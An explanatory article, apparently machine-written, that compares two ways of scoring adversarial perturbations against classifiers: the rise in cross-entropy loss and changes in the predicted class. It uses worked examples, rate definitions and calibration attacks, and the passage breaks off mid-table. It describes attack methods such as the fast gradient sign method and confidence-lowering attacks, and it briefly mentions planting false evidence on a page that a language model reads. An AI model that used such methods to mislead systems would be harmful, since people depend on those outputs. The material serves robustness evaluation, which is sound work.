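# Measuring the harm of an adversarial perturbation by the rise in loss or by a change in the predicted class

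## Classifiers, perturbations and the two ways to score harm

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning classifier, chosen to harm the classifier's output. In the standard example, an attacker shifts every pixel of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had recognised the object now misnames it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for studying such changes: real attackers may use them, they expose a model's worst case, and they show a gap between machine and human abilities. The worst-case reason holds even when nobody is attacking. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but a deliberate search may find one.

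Two measures of an adversarial perturbation's harm are in common use. One is the rise in the loss, a graded penalty on the classifier's scores. The other is a yes-or-no measure of whether the predicted class changed. The two usually agree, but with three or more classes they can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders.

### From an input to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel intensities, and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each of K classes. The logits are written z₁ to z_K, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted class.

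Logits can be any real numbers. To read them as probabilities, a classifier passes them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit is also the most probable. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

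Suppose now that the true class of the input is y. Three quantities describe how well the classifier did.

- The 0-1 loss is 0 if the predicted class is y and 1 if it is not.
- The cross-entropy is −ln p_y, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. In logits it equals −z_y + ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).
- The margin is z_y minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The wrong class with the highest logit is the rival class.

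Papers differ on the sign of the margin, but the two conventions are equivalent. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the sign given above, so an attacker tries to make the margin small. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reverses the sign and treats the margin as a loss that the attacker tries to make large.

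Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts cat, so the 0-1 loss is 0. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. The rival class is dog, so the margin is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The fox logit affects the cross-entropy, through the sum, but not the margin. This small difference causes most of the problems discussed later.

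### Perturbations, budgets and targets

A perturbation δ changes the classifier's input from x to x + δ. The size of δ, measured in a stated norm, may not exceed a budget ε. Without this limit the exercise would be pointless, because an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. For images, every pixel of x + δ must also stay within its permitted range.

Papers usually measure the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The max norm, L∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank perturbations differently. In a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with intensities from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels has a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white has a max norm of 1 and a Euclidean norm of 1. A perturbation budget therefore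 needs to specify its norm. It also needs to specify the pixel scale, because some papers write 8 for what others write as 8/255. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) suggest matching a max-norm budget of ε with a Euclidean budget of ε√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. This formula gives the 2.8 in the example above.

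Norms approximate what people can perceive, but not very well. Carlini and Wagner (2016) also use L0, which counts altered pixels, but acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance perfectly matches human judgement of similarity. They still use norms because earlier work did and because a defence that promises safety within a norm can be tested in that norm.

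An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a wrong class the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, so success at one is stronger evidence for an attack, but withstanding only targeted attacks is weaker evidence for a defence. The claim for *adversarial logit pairing*, a defence for image classifiers, covered only targeted attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) tested the defence on the image collection ImageNet, with random target classes and a max-norm budget of 16/255. The attack produced the target class 98.6% of the time, and the model gave the correct class 0.6% of the time. In the remaining 0.8% of cases the model presumably predicted some other wrong class, which would count as a success only for an untargeted attack.

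Sometimes only one kind of mistake is harmful. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where classifying a malicious program as benign matters but the reverse error may be of no interest.

### Two scores for one perturbation

The loss rise of δ is the loss at x + δ minus the loss at x. It is a real number, and it is negative if the perturbation lowers the loss. The class change of δ is yes if the predicted class at x + δ differs from the predicted class at x, and no otherwise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define a version of each for a population of inputs. Their "adversarial damage" is the average loss rise after an attack, and their "adversarial vulnerability" is the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the class.

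When the clean prediction is right, as with the cat, the perturbed prediction is wrong exactly when the class changes. Here are two perturbations of that photograph, with made-up logits.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | Loss rise | Margin | Class change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | – | 1.0 | – |
| Perturbation A | 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.379 | 0.970 | 0.562 | 0.2 | no |
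| Perturbation B | 1.5, 1.6, −1.0 | 0.457 | 0.783 | 0.375 | −0.1 | yes |

Perturbation A takes probability from cat, the correct class, and splits it between dog and fox, so that cat ends up with little but still comes first. Perturbation B takes less from cat and gives dog just enough to win. A does more harm when harm is measured by the rise in loss, but only B does any when it is measured by a change in the predicted class. This could not happen with two classes, because the cross-entropy would then depend only on the margin. With three or more, a range of cross-entropy values is compatible with both a right and a wrong prediction. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a simple example with three classes and a single-layer network, in which the input that maximises the cross-entropy still has a 0-1 loss of 0.

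### Why searches climb a surrogate

A perturbation δ that causes a wrong prediction maximises the 0-1 loss, but the gradient of that loss is useless for finding δ. The gradient, the usual tool for searching among thousands of pixels, is the list of slopes that gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each pixel.

For example, a perturbation of strength t along one fixed direction might change the cat photograph's logits to 2 − 2t for cat, 1 + 2t for dog and 0 for fox. The margin is then 1 − 4t, so the prediction flips when t passes 0.25. The 0-1 loss is 0 up to that point and 1 after it. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the boundary, even at t = 0.24, and at the boundary the loss jumps and has no slope. Away from the boundary, the 0-1 loss therefore gives a search no indication of which way the boundary lies or how near it is. At t = 0, however, the cross-entropy rises at a rate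 of about 1.16 per unit of t, and the margin falls at a rate of 4.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, met the problem in its purest form, with an attacker who can submit inputs to a model and receives only the predicted label. Estimating slopes by nudging the input and comparing the outputs fails, because the label almost never responds to a small nudge. What remains is a step function, and optimising that directly would need a combinatorial search over a space with far too many dimensions. An attacker who has the logits can build a continuous objective from them and avoid all this. (Cheng and colleagues found another way out for the label-only case, by measuring the distance to the boundary along a direction.)

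Searches therefore maximize a surrogate, a smooth function that replaces the 0-1 loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, and the main alternative is the margin. The practice comes from training, where it has a good justification. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) explains that a training surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low error rate. (Cross-entropy in natural logarithms must first be divided by ln 2 to be an upper bound, as perturbation B shows with a loss of only 0.783 on a wrong prediction.) This argument gives an attacker no guarantee, because raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the 0-1 loss.

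The justification for surrogate losses weakens even in training once inputs are perturbed. Ideally, a model with the lowest possible worst-case surrogate loss would also have the lowest possible worst-case error. For two classes, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives the condition under which a loss has this property, and no convex loss meets it. Cross-entropy therefore fails the condition, because it is convex in the two-class score. Although a gradient search needs a surrogate to start, the surrogate's value alone is poor evidence that an attack has worked.

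### Guiding, deciding, summarising

A measure of harm can be used to guide the search for a perturbation, to decide whether a perturbation counts as a success, or to summarise a model's behaviour over many inputs. The same measure need not be used for all three, and much of the confusion over the two measures goes away once it is clear which use is meant.

The general attack procedure in Gowal and colleagues uses a surrogate loss to guide the search and a separate "loss of interest", typically the 0-1 loss, to decide which input to keep. It is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on an objective, here the surrogate, and returns to the allowed budget after each one. After every step, the procedure evaluates the loss of interest and stores the current input only if that loss exceeds the best so far. With the 0-1 loss, the search can stop at the first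 wrong prediction. A search that passes through both perturbations in the table keeps B if the loss of interest is the 0-1 loss, but if it is cross-entropy, the search keeps A and discards B, a working attack that it had already found.

Foolbox, a Python package for testing the robustness of models, makes the same separation, with different modules for attack algorithms, distances and criteria (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017). The criterion defines what counts as adversarial. The default is misclassification, but a user can ask for a particular target class, or for the original class to drop out of the top k. A user can also require that the probability of the original class fall below a threshold, which turns a graded score into a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.4, perturbation A would succeed and B would fail.

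Summaries come in two main forms, and Carlini and colleagues give both. The first is the worst loss that any perturbation within a fixed budget can cause, averaged over inputs. With the 0-1 loss, this average equals one minus the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which no perturbation within the budget gives a wrong prediction. With cross-entropy, it is an average penalty that doesn't translate directly into a number of mistakes. The second form is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen outcome, averaged over inputs. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, reserve the word "robustness" for this smallest size and call the worst loss within a budget the "adversarial loss".

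Neither measure can be computed exactly, because each depends on the most harmful of a vast number of perturbations, and an attack returns only the most harmful one it found. Uesato and colleagues point out that papers therefore report the harm achieved by one particular attack, which is at most the worst-case harm and can be far below it.

### Two beginnings

Work on fooling classifiers is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, that gradient optimisation is an effective way to fool classifiers. One group introduced the term "adversarial examples". The other, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), used gradients to test how well several common classifiers withstand evasion, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published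 in 2013.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the loss to search for perturbations and the predicted class to decide whether they succeeded. For a given image and a chosen label, they wanted the perturbation of least Euclidean length that makes the classifier give that label. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the loss towards the chosen label, and searched over the weight for a solution that produced the label. They reported the average distortion per pixel, as a root mean square, needed to bring accuracy on the training images to zero. On handwritten digits, a distortion of only 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough for a small network with a test error of 1.64%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, still allowed 51%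 accuracy.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began from the loss. They fixed a max-norm budget, computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, and moved every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raised the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step and does not search for the smallest perturbation. The targeted version steps in the other direction, to reduce the loss for the target class. They argued that the method works because networks behave nearly linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn, so many imperceptible changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output.

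Yet they report their results as error rates. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images, and a deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. For logistic regression, which has two classes and a linear score, the single step is exactly the worst perturbation in the budget by either measure, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% when the task was to tell 3s from 7s. With more classes or layers, the step only approximates the perturbation that raises the loss most, and even that perturbation may not cause an error.

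## Measuring harm by changes in the predicted class

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reported the harm of their one-step attack as an error rate, the simplest of several rates that an evaluator can compute from predicted classes. These rates differ mainly in how they treat inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The choice of rate hardly matters for a classifier that makes few such errors, but it can change the result by tens of percentage points for one that makes many.

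### Four rates and their order

A classifier predicts the class f(x) for an input x. An evaluator has n test inputs x₁ to xₙ with true classes y₁ to yₙ, and an attack returns one perturbation δᵢ for each input xᵢ. The function I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- Class-change rate = (1/n) Σ I( f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ) )
- Accuracy drop = (1/n) Σ [ I( f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ) − I( f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ) ]
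- Attack success rate = Σ I( f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ) / Σ I( f(xᵢ) = yᵢ )
- Robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ I( f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ within the budget )

Some papers call the class-change rate the fooling rate. It does not depend on the true classes, so an evaluator can measure it on unlabelled inputs. Robust accuracy is the only one of the four measures that covers every perturbation within the budget, so an attack can only give an upper bound on it.

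The accuracy drop never exceeds the class-change rate. An input's 0-1 loss rises only if a right prediction becomes wrong, which is also a class change, so the input adds 1 to both counts. Every other input adds 0 or −1 to the accuracy drop and 0 or 1 to the class changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose "damage" for the 0-1 loss is the accuracy drop, point out that a change from one wrong class to another does not affect accuracy. A change from wrong to right widens the gap further because it counts as a class change and raises accuracy. If b of n inputs move between wrong classes and c become right, the class-change rate exceeds the accuracy drop by (b + 2c)/n. If the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, b and c are both 0 and the two rates are equal.

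The same ordering holds in the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines an "adversarial loss", which is one minus the robust accuracy, and a "margin loss", which is the worst-case class-change rate that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call "adversarial vulnerability". The margin loss cannot exceed the adversarial loss, because if x and a nearby point get different classes, at least one of them is wrong. The worst-case class-change rate therefore lies between the worst-case accuracy drop and one minus the robust accuracy, which differ by the clean error rate.

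### A worked table

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean inputs right, and an attack then returns one perturbation per input, with these results.

| Clean prediction | Prediction after the perturbation | Inputs | Class change | Change in 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | no | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | yes | +1 |
| Wrong | Same wrong class | 6 | no | 0 |
| Wrong | Another wrong class | 3 | yes | 0 |
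| Wrong | Right | 1 | yes | −1 |

The class changes for 30 + 3 + 1 = 34 inputs, so the class-change rate is 34%. The classifier gets 60 + 1 = 61 perturbed inputs right, so its accuracy falls by 29 points, from 90% to 61%. The attack success rate is 30 out of 90, or 33.3%.

The estimated robust accuracy is 60%, one point below the accuracy on the perturbed inputs, because the perturbation corrected one input. The classifier got that input wrong when it was clean, and every budget allows a zero perturbation, so the input had already failed before the attack. An evaluator should count an input as robust only if the classifier gets it right both when clean and after every perturbation tried.

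Papers also differ in the denominator they use for the attack success rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the percentage of all inputs that the model misclassifies after the perturbation, whether or not it classified them correctly before. By that definition, the attack in the table scores 39%, and an attack that did nothing would score 10%.

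They ran seven attacks on seven image classifiers, using four collections of medical images and max-norm budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Their main finding was that the success rate had almost no correlation with the size or visibility of the perturbation, and they conclude that the success rate alone is an inadequate measure. A success rate does contain no information about the perturbation's size. But the classifiers had learned from ordinary photographs, and the team did not fine-tune them on medical images, so many of the "successes" were probably clean errors. For the vision transformers, one of the two families of models, the average success rate of white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, was at least 99.5% on every collection, so it varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

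### What a count of labels does well

Many systems act only on the predicted class. A spam filter delivers or withholds a message, and a sorting machine sends a parcel down one chute or another. When the class changes, so does the system's action, so an attack success rate of 33.3% means that the attack turns one in three correct actions into a wrong one. A rise in loss of 0.4 doesn't show how many actions became wrong.

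A count of changed labels also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 makes a classifier far more confident but doesn't change the order of the classes, so its predictions stay the same. Cross-entropy changes with the scale, and this can reverse which of two perturbations is measured as more harmful. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, perturbation A raised the cross-entropy more than perturbation B did. With all logits multiplied by 10, A raises it by 0.24 and B by 1.31. At either scale, only B changes the predicted class.

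Labels also make it easy to combine attacks. Suppose a second attack on the same 100 inputs makes 25 of the 90 right predictions wrong, including 10 that had survived the first attack. Each attack alone leaves at least 60 predictions right, but only 50 survive both, so the estimated robust accuracy is 50%. As an evaluator adds more attacks, the estimate can only fall towards the true value. An evaluator can also combine attacks by taking the largest loss for each input, but on the cat photograph this would keep A and discard B.

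### Near misses

Perturbation A left cat ahead of its nearest rivals by only 0.2, but the class-change rate scores it the same as a perturbation that leaves cat ahead by 5. Two classifiers can therefore have the same robust accuracy at a given budget even though one classifies the remaining correct inputs by a small margin and the other by a large one.

Göpfert and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every point lies at a Euclidean distance of exactly 1 from the boundary between two classes. Raising the budget from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the share of predictions that can change from none to all. An evaluator who tested only the smaller budget would report perfect stability. They propose plotting the share of changed predictions against the budget, which shows the jump but requires many more attacks.

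Reducing each result to a yes or no also makes estimates from small samples unreliable. With 100 inputs, a class-change rate of 34% has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so a three-point gap between two classifiers is weak evidence that they differ. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is about half a point.

### Errors of unequal cost

The 0-1 loss charges the same for every mistake, but a clinic that screens photographs of skin lesions would rather call a harmless lesion malignant than call a malignant one harmless. The natural reply is to weight the count. Let c(y, k) be the cost of predicting class k when the true class is y, with a cost of 0 for a right prediction. The average cost under attack is then

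(1/n) Σ c( yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ) )

and subtracting the average cost on clean inputs gives the rise. If every mistake costs 1, this is the accuracy drop again.

Suppose a clinic rates the harm of a missed malignancy at 20 and of a false alarm at 1. It tests two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 predictions right, and an attack makes 30 of those 90 wrong for each classifier. For the first classifier, 5 of the new errors are missed malignancies and 25 are false alarms, so the added harm is 5 × 20 + 25 = 125. For the second, 1 is a missed malignancy and 29 are false alarms, so the added harm is 20 + 29 = 49. The attack success rate is 33.3% for both.

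Someone has to choose the weights, and people who agree that a missed malignancy is worse may still disagree about whether it is 5 or 50 times worse. With more than two classes, the search for perturbations also has to change, because an ordinary untargeted attack stops at the first wrong class it reaches, which may not be the most harmful one within the budget. To estimate the worst-case harm, an evaluator needs an attack that targets the more harmful classes, for example a separate targeted attack for each wrong class. With 1,000 classes, that means 999 attacks per input.

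Unequal costs also affect how the system should use the classifier's output. If the classifier gives a lesion a 10% probability of being malignant, calling it harmless has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and calling it malignant has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The clinic should therefore treat the lesion as malignant even though "harmless" is much more probable. The break-even probability is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A perturbation that lowers the probability of malignancy from 10% to 4% reverses the clinic's decision without changing the predicted class. For such a system, the evaluator should count changes in the final decision.

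An image collection with 1,000 classes allows 999,000 different mistakes, too many to score individually by hand. Evaluators can instead arrange the classes in a tree and score each mistake by how far up they must go to find a group containing both the true class and the predicted one. Mistaking a cat for a dog scores lower than mistaking a cat for a truck, because cats and dogs are both carnivores, whereas cats and trucks share only a group near the root.

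Such a tree measures similarity, which may have little to do with harm. A poisonous mushroom and its edible lookalike may be close relatives, but confusing them is one of the worst mistakes a mushroom classifier can make. Averaging severity over mistakes can also make a stronger attack look less harmful. If an attack causes 10 mistakes with a severity of 3, the average is 3. A stronger attack that causes the same 10 mistakes and 20 more with a severity of 1 lowers the average to 1.67, although it does more harm. Dividing the total severity by the number of inputs avoids this problem.

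### Attacks that keep every label

No choice of weights lets this measure detect harm from an attack that never changes a label. This matters when a system uses the classifier's confidence (the probability it gives to the predicted class) as well as the label. Many systems act automatically when the confidence is high and refer the case to a person when it is low.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack on this use of confidence. The attack computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels, then takes a step that lowers the confidence if the clean prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times in their experiments, and returns the original image if every attempt fails. Accuracy therefore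 stays the same. The attacker has to know which predictions are right, though predictions from an accurate second model could replace the true labels.

They tested the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The table gives their white-box results for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with max-norm budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the error rate among the predictions a user would accept if they required confidence above some threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds.

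| Budget | Accuracy | Mean cross-entropy | Mean error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.01% | 0.963 | 7.0% |
| 0.00005 | 76.01% | 1.037 | 8.6% |
| 0.0005 | 76.01% | 1.639 | 26.9% |
| 0.005 | 76.01% | 3.237 | 55.5% |

The largest of these budgets is only about 1.3/255. For EfficientNetB0, another image classifier, an attack with the same budget made almost all of the 20% most confident predictions wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attack raised one version's error rate on the inputs it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%.

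These perturbations did no harm by any class-based rate, but they raised the cross-entropy loss, which more than tripled on ResNet50. The loss rises when a perturbation lowers the confidence in a correct prediction, and usually also when it raises the confidence in a wrong one. The attack in effect searches for perturbations that raise the loss without changing the predicted class. Perturbation A on the cat photograph is a small example.

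Later attacks target calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A group with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a gap of 0.2.

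Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged. The first lowers confidence, the second raises it, the third pushes it towards a random target, and the fourth combines the first two in the manner of Galil and El-Yaniv. With K classes, confidence in a correct prediction can fall no lower than 1/K and confidence in a wrong one can rise to 1, so the combined attack can raise the calibration error of a classifier with accuracy q to at most q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K. For a ResNet with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), this maximum is 0.991. The attack raised the error from 0.052 to 0.606, using an average of about 73 queries per image and no access to the model's gradients.

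These perturbations are also harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, a detector called SpectralDefense was 98% accurate against an ordinary label-changing attack, but only 50.5% accurate, about as good as guessing, against the version of the same attack that only raises confidence. Obadinma and colleagues had more success with a repair called compression scaling, which left the attacked ResNet with a calibration error of 0.218. It maps low confidences to high ones on the assumption that the classifier is usually right, which would be a poor assumption for a less accurate classifier.

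The rise in loss does not capture the harm of every calibration attack. An attack that raises confidence in a correct prediction lowers the cross-entropy loss. The confidence-raising attack on the same ResNet pushed average confidence to 99.6% and more than doubled the calibration error, to 0.124, although it must have lowered the loss on most images.

Calibration error is also a flawed measure of harm. It describes a set of predictions, so it cannot score a single perturbation, and opposite errors within a group can cancel. An attack can also lower it. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, maximised or minimised the cross-entropy while holding the predicted class fixed. With a budget of 2/255, maximising the cross-entropy for the true class raised the calibration error of a ResNet50 on ImageNet from 3.70% to 47.23%,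 while minimising the cross-entropy reduced the calibration error to 1.06%.

A guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the label still allows the confidence to change, so Emde and colleagues add bounds on the confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. If a perturbation can move the confidence only between l and u, a correct prediction contributes at most (1 − l)² to the score and a wrong prediction at most u². For example, a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.8 normally contributes 0.04, but if an attack could lower that confidence to 0.6, the bound is 0.16. The worst-case expected calibration error has no such simple formula, so they approximate it numerically.

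Most of the classifiers in these experiments had no defence against ordinary attacks. An ordinary attack with a similar budget would probably have changed most of their predictions, so an evaluator who measured robust accuracy would already have known they were fragile. The experiments are strong evidence that the class-change rate is a poor way to score a perturbation, but weaker evidence that robust accuracy is a poor way to score a model.

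Models that resist label changes are more informative test cases. Emde and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs. Their most harmful attack at the same budget raised its calibration error from 9.03% to 13.54%, a much smaller rise than for the undefended model. Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training gave an EfficientNetB0 little benefit overall, but the benefit varied with the budget. At a budget of 0.0005, the adversarially trained model's mean error rate among accepted predictions was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version. At 0.005, the rates were about equal, at 57.0% and 55.3%.

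*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends calibration attacks beyond images to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments. The attacker adds or removes links to the target node. In the paper's example, a fraudster makes new connections until the fraud score falls from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", but the score is less useful for automatic action. On PubMed, a network of scientific papers, the confidence-lowering attack raised the calibration error from 0.055 without an attack to 0.135, even though the team had recalibrated the model beforehand. The confidence-raising attack was less reliable and increased the error in only 13 of 20 combinations of dataset and recalibration method.

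Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable. This holds for an ideal confidence-lowering attack, which lowers every confidence to 1/K, producing a calibration error of accuracy minus 1/K. Their formula for the confidence-raising attack also increases with accuracy, but this cannot be right for the usual calibration error. A model that is always right and fully confident has an error of 0, while the formula gives (K − 1)/K.

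There is less evidence for language models. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers attacks on the confidence that models such as GPT-4 state in words. Calibration was generally poor before the attacks, and the attacks made calibration worse in most cases when the models rated their confidence on a verbal scale. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), the attacker plants false evidence on a page that a model reads before it chooses an action. Class-based rates capture the resulting changes in the answers, but not how confident the models remain. Under this attack, accuracy was 36.60% and mean confidence was 75.99%.

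An evaluator can use a simple count and still catch confident mistakes by counting only the wrong predictions that the system would act on. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, did this for several methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a max-norm budget of 8/255. They report the share of inputs that a model both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over thresholds, and find that higher robust accuracy does not reliably lower this share. For example, averaged over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but had a slightly higher share of accepted errors (8.00% against 7.85%). That increase comes entirely from the clean images. On attacked images, IKL-AT had fewer accepted errors with all four image-augmentation schemes they tried.

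Suppose a user accepts an error rate of at most 5% among the answers that the model gives. By their figures, a model trained with TRADES-AWP, one of the strongest existing methods in the comparison, could then answer only 26% of the attacked images. Its accuracy on attacked images was about 52%, so it could have answered about 55% of them if its confidence had perfectly separated right from wrong predictions.

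## Measuring harm by the rise in loss

The loss rise registers the attacks on confidence that a count of changed labels misses. With cross-entropy it also has a simple reading. Since the loss is −ln p_y,

loss rise = ln( p_y on the clean input / p_y on the perturbed input )

The rise therefore depends only on the factor by which the perturbation divides the probability of the true class, p_y. A rise of 0.693 (ln 2) means the probability was halved, and a rise of 2.303 (ln 10) means it was divided by ten. Halving p_y from 0.98 to 0.49 gives the same rise as halving it from 0.02 to 0.01, but with ten classes only the first drop can make a correct prediction wrong. To learn about the predicted class, an evaluator has to look at the loss after the perturbation as well as the rise.

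### What a loss value reveals about the class

A loss below ln 2 guarantees a correct prediction, because the true class then has more than half of the probability and no other class can match it. With K classes, a loss above ln K guarantees a wrong prediction, because the true class then has a probability of less than 1/K. The other K − 1 classes share more than (K − 1)/K, so at least one of them has more than 1/K.

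Between these two values, the loss does not determine whether the prediction is right. When p_y is between 1/K and 1/2, the loss is −ln p_y however the other classes share the remaining probability. If they share it evenly, each gets (1 − p_y)/(K − 1), which is less than p_y, and the prediction is right. If one of them gets almost all of it, that class has more than p_y, and the prediction is wrong.

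| Classes | Surely right if the loss is below | Surely wrong if the loss is above | Probabilities of the true class that leave the prediction open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | none |
| 3 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 4.605 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.001 to 0.5 |

The same thresholds follow from the margin, m. Written in differences between logits, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y)), with the sum running over the wrong classes. The rival contributes exp(−m) to the sum, and each of the other K − 2 wrong classes contributes something between 0 and exp(−m). Hence

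ln(1 + exp(−m)) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m))

At the decision boundary, where the margin m is 0, the lower and upper bounds on the loss are ln 2 and ln K. With two classes the bounds are equal, so the loss is exactly ln(1 + exp(−m)). It falls steadily as the margin grows, and it is about 0.693 at the boundary. With more classes, a given loss only narrows the margin to a range of width ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

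These bounds also show that the loss reflects near misses, which a class-change rate does not count. With ten classes, the loss is at least 0.598 if a perturbation leaves the true class ahead by 0.2, and at most 0.059 if it leaves the true class ahead by 5.

In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) count this sensitivity as a fault. In their example, two classes have logits t and 0, and the first is correct. The prediction is right for every positive t, but the cross-entropy, ln(1 + exp(−t)), keeps falling as t grows. The loss can therefore differ between classifiers that make identical predictions, which is one reason it can rank models differently from robust accuracy. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, because early warning of failure requires a measure that varies among correct predictions, whereas such variation would distort a count of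 failures.

Real mistakes can have losses at which a correct prediction is also possible. In *Mixing between the Cross Entropy and the Expectation Loss Terms* (2021), a small ResNet got 3,234 of 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images wrong after 70 epochs of training. For 611 of them, or 19%, the true class still had a probability above 0.2, which means a loss below 1.61, far under the 4.605 at which an error becomes certain. A lower loss on a wrong prediction was still a sign that the prediction was closer to being right. Twenty epochs later, the network classified 38% of those 611 images correctly, but only 3.4% of the other 2,623.

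### Two perturbations of a ten-class prediction

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and splits the remaining 0.10 evenly among the others. Two perturbations, A and B, correspond to the A and B in the cat photograph example. After A, the classifier gives the true class 0.19 and each of the nine others 0.09. After B, it gives the true class 0.45, one other class 0.55, and the remaining eight almost nothing.

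| Input | True class | Rival class | Cross-entropy | Loss rise | Class change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
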